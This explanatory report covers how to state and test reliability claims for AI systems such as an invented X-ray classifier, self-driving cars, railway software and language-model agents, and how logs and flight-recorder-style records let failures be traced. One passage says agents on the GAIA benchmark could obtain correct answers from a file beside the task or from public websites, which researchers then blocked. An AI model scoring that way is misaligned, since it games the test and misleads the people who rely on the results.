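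B's advantage depends on somebody recognising the difficult cases in time and having a better way to handle them. A taxi company can route its cars around a junction they handle badly, but not around children who run into the road. B's errors would also all affect the same people. Hospitals use portable scanners for patients too ill to move, so if staff forget the rule one night, the sickest patients suffer the consequences.

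"Failing at random" can mean two things here. If A gives different answers to the same image on different runs, the hospital can run it three times and take the majority answer, which would cut the error rate from 5% to about 0.7%. But most image classifiers give the same answer every time, so running them again doesn't help. Their errors are random only in the sense that nobody can see what the misread images have in common.

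*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, illustrates the same idea with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an expected performance of 62.5%. Success depends only on how winding the road is for one system, only on how thick the fog is for another, and on both, in a fairly simple way, for two more. The last two show no pattern that a simple formula could capture. Zhou and colleagues want developers to build a second model that predicts from the road and the weather whether the driving system will succeed, so that passengers can know before they set off. The hospital's rule about portable scanners is a very simple predictor of this kind.

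They also argue that predictability should take priority over performance. That seems too strong, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. It would be fairer to compare how many errors remain after people take over the cases they know to be difficult.

### Writing a claim that a test could refute

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the definition of reliability that NIST uses, which requires a stated time and stated conditions. A claim that leaves these out can't be disproved, because its author can always reply that the failures happened at a time or under conditions the claim wasn't meant to cover.

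The railway industry has begun to define operating conditions for AI. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), writing from the train manufacturer Alstom, say that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it. They want to borrow the idea of stated operating conditions (the "operational design domain") from self-driving cars, and they describe a 2025 German specification that adapts it to rail. In their example, a model checks photographs of welds for defects. Experts set limits on image brightness and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted by up to 5 millimetres.

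These limits are useful because anyone can check a photograph against them without knowing how the model works. They don't say how many defects the model finds within the limits, so they are only part of a claim. For the invented X-ray system, a complete claim might read like this:

> Version 4.2 flags at least 85% of collapsed lungs on frontal chest X-rays of adults taken on scanner models P and Q. Two radiologists who cannot see the system's output decide which lungs have collapsed. The test must support the 85% figure with 95% confidence. The system gives no result for any other image, and a radiologist reads those images in the order they arrive.

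The operating conditions in this claim must be ones that somebody can check at the time of use. The patient's age and the scanner model are usually in the image file, but whether the patient has a chest drain may not be, so "patients without a drain" would be harder to enforce, even though it matters a great deal. For a car, "good visibility" would be similarly hard to enforce.

The measure should be sensitivity, not accuracy, because 98% of the images are negative and a system that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. The hospital also needs a limit on false flags, or the developer could meet the claim by flagging everything. The hospital should set the 85% threshold based on what it can tolerate, before anyone sees the results. People often confuse this threshold with the confidence level, which sets how strong the evidence has to be.

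The last sentence of the claim covers what happens when the system is outside its operating conditions. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, note that under ISO 21448, a safety standard that originated with road vehicles, engineers should define the operating conditions, detect when the system has left them and trigger a safe fallback. For the X-ray system, the fallback takes little extra effort because a radiologist reads the image anyway. A train can usually brake, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its designers need a fallback that keeps it flying.

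### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system has gone through n independent trials without a failure. Its failure rate is probably low, but it needn't be zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting through one trial safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can then ask how high p could be before a clean record became a surprise. Taking "surprise" to mean a chance of 5%, we solve

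(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. This means that if the rate were 1% or more, a run of 300 clean trials would happen at most about one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%.

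One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. After fixing the fault, the developer can't count the earlier trials as failure-free, because they tested a different system.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate was no higher, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would increase the number of miles needed. Estimating the death rate of a car about as safe as a human driver to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

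Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a developer can estimate their rate sooner. In a 2025 paper in Traffic Injury Prevention, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo compared its crash rates with those of human drivers. The paper covered 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver through January 2025. For crashes between vehicles at intersections, Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 96% lower than the human benchmark, with a 95% interval from 87% to 99%. For crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death, the reduction was 85%, but the interval was wider, from 39% to 99%, because there were so few such crashes. An earlier study by the same group covered 7.1 million miles and found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.8 for human drivers.

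Waymo's employees did the analysis and the company supplied the mileage, which is a reason for caution. But the crash data came from reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator, and the figures for human drivers came from police and state records, so outsiders can check much of the work. Kusano and colleagues also matched the benchmark to the places and types of road where the cars drove. This makes the comparison fairer, but it gives little information about driving in snow or on country lanes.

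Waymo's results are good evidence that its cars injure fewer people under these conditions, but 56.7 million miles is too few to show whether they also cause fewer deaths. Even if nobody had died in any crash over that distance, the rule of three would put the upper bound at about 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate. I think most people would be convinced by the argument that a car that causes far fewer serious injuries probably causes fewer deaths too, but that argument rests on reasoning about how crashes happen rather than on measured deaths.

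### Failure rates that testing cannot reach

Railways set much stricter limits. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues list the range of tolerable hazard rates, per hour and per function, for each safety integrity level (SIL) in European railway standards. On the Copenhagen Metro, for example, interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, is SIL 4, and door control is SIL 3. The rule of three gives the failure-free running time needed to establish each level by testing alone.

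| Level | Hazard rate must be below | Failure-free hours needed | One train, running non-stop | 1,000 trains, running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 to 13 days |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |

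Aviation's standard is even stricter. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and showing that a system meets this target would take 3 billion failure-free hours.

Two papers from 1993 explain why engineers can't easily avoid this problem. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing can't measure such low failure rates in software, however good the test. The usual answer is redundancy. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But earlier experiments had found that programs written separately often fail on the same inputs. To show that two programs fail independently, engineers would have to observe how often they fail together, which takes as long as testing the pair directly.

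Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They showed that if we start with no useful opinion about the failure rate and then see T hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is T/(T + t). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of getting through the next year. Any greater confidence must rest on other evidence, such as the simplicity of the design, a mathematical proof or experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could support the most extreme claims made for software.

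Engineers understand why traditional signalling works, so they can draw on a good deal of this other evidence. They have much less of it for a neural network. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues point out that typical accuracy targets for AI models, 80% to 99%, fall far short of what the hazard rates in the table require. They are right about the gap, but the figures can't be compared directly because accuracy is measured per decision and a hazard rate counts dangerous failures per hour.

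Converting one into the other requires knowing how often the system faces a dangerous situation and what else could prevent harm. Suppose an obstacle appears on a line once in every 1,000 hours of running, and an AI detector misses 1% of obstacles. It then misses one every 100,000 hours, which is just outside SIL 1. If a second safeguard fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and the two fail independently, the combined rate is one failure in 100 million hours, at the edge of SIL 4. But if half of the detector's misses happen in fog so thick that the second safeguard can't detect the obstacle either, the combined rate is about one in 200,000 hours, which is 500 times worse and only good enough for SIL 1. This is an example of Butler and Finelli's problem, and it means a designer should care more about having a second safeguard that doesn't depend on visibility than about raising the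 detector's detection rate from 99% to 99.5%.

Some methods produce a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no change to an individual input below a certain size will alter the output. The proof covers infinitely many variations, which could never all be tested. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest that when the guaranteed size is too small, the system could pass the case to a slower method or to a person. However, a certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. Certificates also usually cover only small changes, far smaller than the difference between a picture of a fallen tree in the rain and one in sunshine.

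### How many collapsed lungs are enough

The X-ray claim is far easier to test, because it tolerates failures and a hospital sees ten collapsed lungs a day. Suppose radiologists confirm 100 of them over ten days and the system has flagged 90. The usual rough formula for the lower limit on sensitivity, with 95% confidence, is

0.90 − 1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100) = 0.851.

About 100 confirmed positives, of which the system catches 90, are not quite enough to support the claim "sensitivity is at least 85%". They seem to be enough under the formula, but its lower limit is slightly too high when sensitivity is near 100%. The exact lower limit is just under 84%. If the true sensitivity were exactly 85%, the system would still catch 90 or more out of 100 about one time in ten, rather than one time in twenty. With 150 positives, of which the system catches 135, the exact calculation does support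 the claim. Ten days are therefore enough for a first estimate, but supporting the claim statistically takes fifteen.

Even then, a system whose true sensitivity is 90% could fail by chance. It will catch fewer than 90% of positives in roughly half of all tests, and would fail those tests if they allowed no margin. To give such a system an 80% chance of passing, the hospital needs about 280 positives, which takes about four weeks to collect.

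Collecting enough cases takes longer for smaller groups of patients. If only one in five patients with a collapsed lung has no chest drain yet, as in the earlier example, the hospital sees two such patients a day and needs 75 days to collect 150. These are the patients for whom the system matters most, but a hospital that stops after fifteen days will have tested its claim mainly on patients who already have a drain.

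All of these calculations rest on assumptions that are easy to break:

- The trials have to be independent. Five images of one patient are not five trials, and a fault in one scanner can spoil a whole day's images together.
- The test cases have to resemble the future ones. This is the problem of like cases again, and no sample size solves it.
- The reference answers have to be right. If radiologists check only the images that the system flags, they will never find the ones it missed, and its measured sensitivity will be 100%.
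- Someone has to fix the number of cases in advance. A developer who keeps testing until the figures look good, and then stops, will overstate the result.
- The system has to stay the same.

The last assumption often fails in practice. If the developer updates the X-ray system every two weeks, each version processes about 140 cases of collapsed lung, so the hospital never collects the 150 it needs for any one version. It can, however, keep a large set of old images with known answers and run each new version on them before installation, which takes hours instead of weeks. But those images come from last year's patients and scanners, so the hospital can detect any changes since then only through monitoring.

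The same goes for the cars and trains. Running a thousand trains for 34 years could in theory establish SIL 4, but no operator would leave the software unchanged for that long.

### General-purpose models and agents

A claim about an X-ray system can list the system's operating conditions because the system does one thing. People use general-purpose language models for almost anything, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that these models have no specification to verify them against. Users still need to know which requests a model will handle correctly.

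A model that can do hard tasks may still fail at easy ones. In a 2024 Nature paper, Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on problems such as additions, anagrams and science questions. The models did worse on questions that people found harder, but even the larger models had no range of easy questions that they reliably answered correctly. If a model sometimes fails on easy questions, its users can't use difficulty to decide which answers to check. The larger models also declined to answer less often than earlier models and gave plausible wrong answers more often. The models tested are now several generations old, so their exact error rates no longer matter much, but the test is worth repeating.

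An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a database, so its errors can have consequences before anyone reads its answer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used 165 research and reasoning tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made some of the tools fail and asked the agent after each task how confident it was.

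Their twelve measures include these:

| Measure | How it works | What a low score means |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks | The same request sometimes works and sometimes doesn't |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy on reworded instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1 | Success depends on the user's choice of words |
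| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success | The agent is over- or underconfident in general |
| Discrimination | How often a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure, over all such pairs | Confidence doesn't help to pick out the failures |
| Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome | The agent's forecasts of its own success are poor |

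An agent that succeeds on all five runs of a task, or fails on all five, scores 1 for outcome consistency. An agent that succeeds on four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds on three scores 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" for the last three measures, meaning the agent's ability to forecast its own failures. This leaves out people's ability to forecast them. A user may know from experience that an agent is bad at refunds even if the agent is always confident.

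They conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the same group publishes its scores, gives the highest overall reliability, 0.87, to an agent that is 74.6% accurate. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scores 0.85. More detailed figures for Google's models are on Princeton University's *Provider* page for the company:

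| Model | Test | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The fall in discrimination on GAIA is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use these agents safely. Guessing would give a score of 0.5. The newer model's average confidence is closer to its overall success rate, but its confidence in each answer is a much poorer guide to which answers are wrong. This makes it more like System A and less like System B than the older model was. Someone who checked only low-confidence answers would have caught a larger share of the failures with the older model, although it had far more of them.

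Rabanser and colleagues report an exception on τ-bench, where discrimination has generally improved in recent models. But with only 26 tasks, an agent that is right 80% of the time produces about five tasks' worth of failed runs, which is very little evidence of whether it can recognise failures.

The claim that reliability has barely improved also looks too pessimistic for these two models. On τ-bench, the share of failed runs fell from 41% to 19% and the shortfall from a perfect reliability score fell from 0.28 to 0.14, so both roughly halved. On GAIA, reliability lagged, with failures down by about 60% and the shortfall by less than 40%. The tracker reports that two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, did worse and were no more reliable on GAIA than the models before them. According to Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, its consistency score, which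 also covers the steps it takes and the resources it uses, was 0.84 on one of the two tests but only 0.61 on the other.

The overall score can also be misleading. Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, succeeded on only 20.5% of the τ-bench tasks, but Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives it 0.76 for outcome consistency and a perfect score for prompt robustness. It mostly failed in the same way every time, which is a kind of reliability but not a useful one.

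The Brier score, which makes up a third of the total, depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. An agent that is right 79% of the time and reports 79% confidence for every task scores about 0.83, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.80 on GAIA, slightly worse than it would have scored by reporting its average accuracy for every task.

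The tests themselves needed correction. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the full set and 71.8% on the 26 sound tasks. Wrong keys also make an agent look overconfident, because answers it is rightly sure of can be marked wrong. The Princeton group found that agents on GAIA could get the correct answers from a file stored next to the task or from public websites, and it blocked access to both. It also corrected an error in its formula for outcome consistency, which had given zero to every task without a unanimous result.

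Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports a test of 18 models on routine office tasks. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, solved 52% of the tasks in all five runs. Toloka sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding problems, but the result is broadly in line with the Princeton group's finding that agents often can't repeat their successes.

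How much an agent's predictability matters depends on what it is allowed to do alone. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A programmer who reads every suggestion can reject the bad ones, but an agent acting alone can cancel a customer's booking by mistake before anyone has a chance to stop it.

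A deployer who wants to let an agent act alone should therefore write the same kind of claim as for the X-ray system, but for a much narrower job than the model could attempt. An airline might let an agent handle refunds below a certain amount on one type of ticket, require it to pass everything else to a person, and set a limit on how often it may pay out the wrong sum. If the agent handles 26 different requests five times each without a mistake, the airline should count 26 trials when estimating the error rate on new requests, because repeated runs of one request are little evidence of how the agent will handle a different one. The upper bound on that error rate is about 11%, compared with about 2.3% if all 130 runs counted as separate trials. To get the bound below 1%, the airline would need to test about 300 different requests, drawn from those its customers actually make, with no wrong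 refunds.

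## Recording what the system did so that outcomes can be traced

A system that meets its claim will still fail sometimes. The hypothetical X-ray system, which is claimed to catch 85% of collapsed lungs, may miss 15 of every 100 and still meet that claim. When it misses one, the hospital has to find out what happened, relying mostly on what the system recorded at the time.

### From questions to log fields

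After a missed X-ray, an investigator will ask what the system received, which version ran, what it produced, what the radiologist saw and did, and what had recently changed. The log is the time-ordered record that a system writes of its inputs, outputs, actions and state. It must include all of this information because nobody can reconstruct most of it later. The developer may have replaced the software, and the radiologist won't remember one image out of that day's 500.

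The questions are harder than they look. The model may not receive the image that the scanner took, because other software often crops and shrinks it first. The model's version number doesn't settle how the system behaved either, since the hospital may be able to change the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. And a flag that the model produces may never reach the radiologist's screen. The log needs separate fields for all of these, as in this invented entry:

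| Question | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system receive? | Image | Archive number 88213, with the file's hash |
| | Preparation | Cropping software 1.9 |
| | Operating conditions | Adult, frontal image, scanner model P |
| | Time received | 9 March, 09:14:02 |
| Which version ran? | Model | 4.2, with the file's hash |
| | Threshold for a flag | 0.50 |
| What did it produce? | Score | 0.31 |
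| | Result | No flag, 09:14:05 |
| What did the radiologist see and do? | Display | Ordinary reading list, no mark on the image |
| | Opened | Radiologist 07, 15:52:10 |
| | Finding | Collapsed lung, 15:55:40 |
| What had changed? | Model | Developer replaced 4.1 with 4.2 on 12 January |
| | Settings | Technician 03 raised the threshold from 0.25 to 0.50 on 3 March; head of radiology approved |

(A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. If the file changes, so does the code.)

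The image met the operating conditions, so the miss counts against the developer's claim if that claim was for a threshold of 0.50. Until 3 March, a score of 0.31 would have produced a flag. Six days after somebody raised the threshold, presumably to reduce false alarms, a patient with a collapsed lung waited more than six and a half hours for a radiologist to open the image. The next question is whether anyone measured sensitivity at the new threshold before approving it.

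The finding came hours after the result, so the system should add it as a new entry linked to the original and leave the original unchanged. It should also log every image, because a hospital that logged only flagged images to save space would have no record of the cases the system missed.

### The flight recorder

Aviation has kept records of this kind since 1958. eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, the American rule for airliners, lists 91 quantities, some of which must be recorded only if the aircraft already measures them. Airliners built since August 2002 must record 88 of these, and Boeing 737s must also record the other three, which concern the rudder system.

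The list includes both the pilot's control inputs and the positions of the control surfaces, so investigators can tell whether the pilot did not pull back or the elevator did not move. It also includes the autopilot's mode, the main warnings and the format of the cockpit displays. The recorder must run from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll, and the airline must keep the data from the last 25 hours of operation. After a serious accident, the airline must remove the recorder and preserve the data for at least 60 days.

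A separate recorder captures voices and other sounds in the cockpit. It kept 30 minutes of sound when regulators introduced it in 1966 and later kept two hours, which was often too short. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over aircraft waiting there. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains that the recorder had overwritten the crew's conversation before the airline's officials learned how serious the event was. American accident investigators listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which this happened, and have counted at least 14 more since. The FAA now requires 25 hours on newly built aircraft, which adds at most about $5,200 to the cost of each recorder.

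A major crash usually cuts the power, which stops the recorder and preserves the last two hours. After a near miss, the aircraft keeps flying and the recorder keeps overwriting old data. Most failures of an X-ray system are like the near miss, because nothing stops and the next image arrives a few minutes later. Records therefore have to be kept for longer than people take to notice a failure. Notification took 46 hours in the San Francisco case and four days after a loss of pitch control at Austin in 2013. Even a 25-hour recorder could have lost the data if those aircraft had kept flying.

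### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. They argued that investigators would need it to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it. The argument about investigation is much stronger than the one about trust, because many people already use driver-assistance systems without asking what they record.

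The proposal left most of the engineering open. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) lists what researchers still had to work out: which data to record, how often, over what period, and how to protect privacy. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues offered a first draft of a standard for robots that interact with people. The draft has fields for camera images, sound, touch, battery level, the command sent to each motor, the position the motor reached, and the robot's decision and the reason for it. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries.

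Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot disturb the robot. The draft makes nearly all the operational fields optional, including the decision and the reason for it. A manufacturer could apparently comply with a recorder that stored little more than times and checksums. The fields are optional partly because robots differ in their sensors, but a regulator adopting the draft would have to set a minimum for what must be recorded.

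An earlier paper, *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), illustrates what such a record could contribute. In its imagined case, an elderly woman, Rose, falls at home and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The robot's log for the previous 24 hours shows that it kept losing its connection to the home's central hub and asked aloud for help. The log has no entry for the fall because the robot never detected it. The investigators learn about the probable cause of the sensor damage only from the cleaner, who regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant.

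The case is invented, so it can't show that the method works. The same project later staged mock accidents with volunteers. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which investigators combined a wearable robot's log with interviews.

### Recorders in cars

Cars have for years carried a simpler device, the event data recorder. The EU's legal definition, on EUR-Lex, covers data about the vehicle's motion just before and during a crash, and excludes sound and video. The recorder saves its data when it detects a physical trigger, such as a jolt above a set threshold or a firing airbag, so a car that brakes late and just misses a cyclist may leave no record.

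Automated driving raises the question of whether the driver or the system was in control, which this recorder was not designed to answer. The UN addresses this with the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). Doherty (2021), in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, says its purpose is to record the system's status and faults, and the driver's status, so that investigators can establish the cause of a crash. GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* adds that the DSSAD's designers paid particular attention to liability.

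UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). This recorder makes a time-stamped entry when, for example, the lane-keeping system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre. A note in the regulation equates 2,500 entries with about six months of use. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*, the working group has since moved its guidance into the annexes of a broader regulation on automated driving systems.

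| Recorder | What it stores | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder (US airliners) | Flight path, pilot inputs, control surfaces, autopilot, warnings | Last 25 hours of operation |
| Cockpit voice recorder (US) | Speech, radio and cockpit sounds | 2 hours; 25 hours on newly built aircraft |
| Event data recorder in a car | Motion just before and during a crash | As little as 30 seconds |
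| DSSAD | Who or what was driving, takeover requests, faults | About six months of entries |
| Ethical black box (2022 draft) | Sensor data, motor commands, decisions | Until the memory is full |

The records from cars are good evidence of who was driving but much weaker evidence of why an automated car failed to brake for a pedestrian, because the car's main input is often video, which the crash recorder leaves out. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, advised the British government on which data the newer regulation should require for monitoring safety and investigating incidents. Until regulators settle that list, buyers of automated vehicles should ask the manufacturer what sensor data it keeps and for how long.

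### Detail, retention and access

The X-ray log needs little storage. If a text entry takes two kilobytes, 500 entries a day add up to about 365 megabytes a year. The images, at ten megabytes each, would take up about 1.8 terabytes a year, but the hospital archives them anyway, so the log needs only each image's archive number and hash. The hospital must then keep each image in the archive at least as long as the log keeps its entry.

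Privacy is harder, partly because the log describes staff as well as patients. An entry that shows when a radiologist opened and reported an image also shows how fast that radiologist works. Air Data News' *FAA mandates 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on new aircraft* reports a similar worry among pilots, whose unions objected to longer recordings because of privacy, control over access and the effect on conversation in the cockpit. The FAA replied that existing protections limit the use of recordings and that concerns about how airlines handle them are a matter for the airlines, which is unlikely to reassure pilots who distrust their airline.

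Winfield and colleagues explain that aviation safety investigators keep their work separate from any effort to assign blame so that people will speak openly. A hospital could similarly bar managers from using the log to assess individual radiologists, but it can't promise that a court will never see the log. If staff expect punishment, they may leave images open longer to look careful, which would make the log a less reliable record of what they did.

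Before any accident happens, the hospital should decide who can see the records. The developer needs scores and settings to find faults, but seldom needs names. An injured patient has an interest in seeing the full entry for their own image, and should not have to depend on the goodwill of whoever might be at fault.

### Clocks

Investigators usually have to combine logs from several machines, and the order of events may decide who was responsible. Suppose the X-ray server's clock runs three minutes fast. The server flags an image at 09:14:05 but records the time as 09:17:05. The radiologist opens the image at 09:16:00 by the workstation's clock, which is correct, and dismisses it. In the combined record, the radiologist appears to have opened the image before the server flagged it, although the flag had already been on the screen for almost two minutes.

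The American rule deals with this by requiring the flight data recorder to store either the times when a pilot presses the radio button or another signal for matching its data to the voice recording. The draft by Winfield and colleagues includes two times in every operational entry, one from the robot's clock and one from the recorder's. For the hospital, it's enough to synchronise all the clocks from one source and log the remaining difference every day.

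### Showing that nobody altered an entry

People with access to a log may have reasons to change it after an accident. A chain of hashes, which are short codes computed from data, makes such changes visible. The program computes each entry's hash from that entry and the previous hash, so changing an entry would change its hash and every later one.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which nobody can calculate quickly by hand, but a toy version works in the same way. Start from 500. For each new entry, multiply the previous code by 7, add the score in hundredths and keep the last three digits. The first image scores 0.12, so its code is 500 × 7 + 12 = 3,512, which becomes 512. Now suppose someone changes the second score from 0.31 to 0.61, so that the system appears to have flagged the image:

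| Image | Original score | Original code | Altered score | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 512 | 12 | 512 |
| 2 | 31 | 615 | **61** | 645 |
| 3 | 84 | 389 | 84 | 599 |
| 4 | 7 | 730 | 7 | 200 |

An auditor who recalculates the codes gets 645 where the log has 615, and every later code is wrong too. A careful forger would replace all the later codes, which makes the chain consistent again but changes its last code from 730 to 200. The hospital therefore has to send the latest code regularly to someone outside its control, such as a regulator. If the regulator holds 730, the forgery is obvious. With the toy formula, a forger could change another entry to get back to 730, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

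The ethical black box draft specifies a separate non-cryptographic checksum for each record. This detects accidental damage, but anyone who alters a record can compute a new checksum for it. A version meant for disputes over liability would need stronger protection against tampering.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. It also complicates lawful deletion, because removing an entry breaks the chain, just as changing one does. If the log contains only the hash of an image, the hospital can delete the image and leave the chain intact.

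### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the systems after release, and oversee their operation.

The article lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the results. The article doesn't require logging inputs that produced no match, so a system could comply without keeping any record of the people it failed to recognise. It lists no fields for an X-ray system, so the developer has to derive them from the system's purpose.

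Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* describes the matching duty for deployers in Article 26(6). Six months is ample for a system that detects collapsed lungs, because doctors usually discover a missed one within days. If a system looks for early tumours, a missed tumour may not be discovered for a year or two, so six months would be far too short and the provider would find it hard to argue that it suits the system's purpose.

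datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes two further duties. Providers must explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and must give the authorities access to them on request.

These rules do not apply yet. In 2026 EU lawmakers postponed them in a package of amendments known as the Omnibus:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
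| Uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The Act leaves cars, trains and aircraft largely to their own sector's legislation.

The delay is partly due to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which had fallen behind in writing the detailed requirements companies could follow to show compliance. An international standard on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached the draft stage by 2025. A hospital buying a system now should write the log fields and retention period into the contract instead of waiting.

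*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors won't satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that existed only on paper. The sample entry has this weakness, since it records that a radiologist opened the image but not whether the radiologist believed the system had already ruled out a collapsed lung. The legal argument seems less certain, because Article 12 requires records of relevant events and doesn't mention people's understanding of their roles.

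### Agents and work spread over several companies

An X-ray system produces one result from one image, but an AI agent works in several steps, and its log has to cover all of them. Suppose an airline lets its agent pay refunds of up to 200 euros. A customer is due 1,200 Swedish kronor, about 110 euros, but receives 1,200 euros.

| Step | Who or what acted | Action | Permission | Triggered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
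| 1 | Customer | Asked for a refund on a booking | None needed | – |
| 2 | Airline's agent | Looked up the fare; database returned "1,200 SEK" | Read bookings | Step 1 |
| 3 | Airline's agent | Sent "refund 1,200" to the payment company's agent | Send payment requests | Step 2 |
| 4 | Payment company's agent | Paid 1,200 euros | Pay on the airline's instruction | Step 3 |

The airline's agent dropped the currency, and the payment company's agent assumed euros. The 200-euro limit didn't help, because the airline had applied it to payments and not to requests for payment. The payment company's log shows only a valid instruction that its agent carried out, so someone has to join the two logs to find the fault. Both companies therefore need to attach the same identifier to every step that follows from the customer's request, and to record which step triggered which.

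The log should record what permissions the agent had at the time and who granted them. The agent also needs its own identity. If it uses an employee's login, the log will attribute the agent's refunds to the employee. The log should contain the full text of what each tool returned, because a web page or database may have changed by the next day. These details make an agent's log more sensitive than most, since an agent that reads a mailbox can copy private letters into it. The agent should not have permission to edit or delete its log, for the same reason that data flows only one way into the ethical black box.

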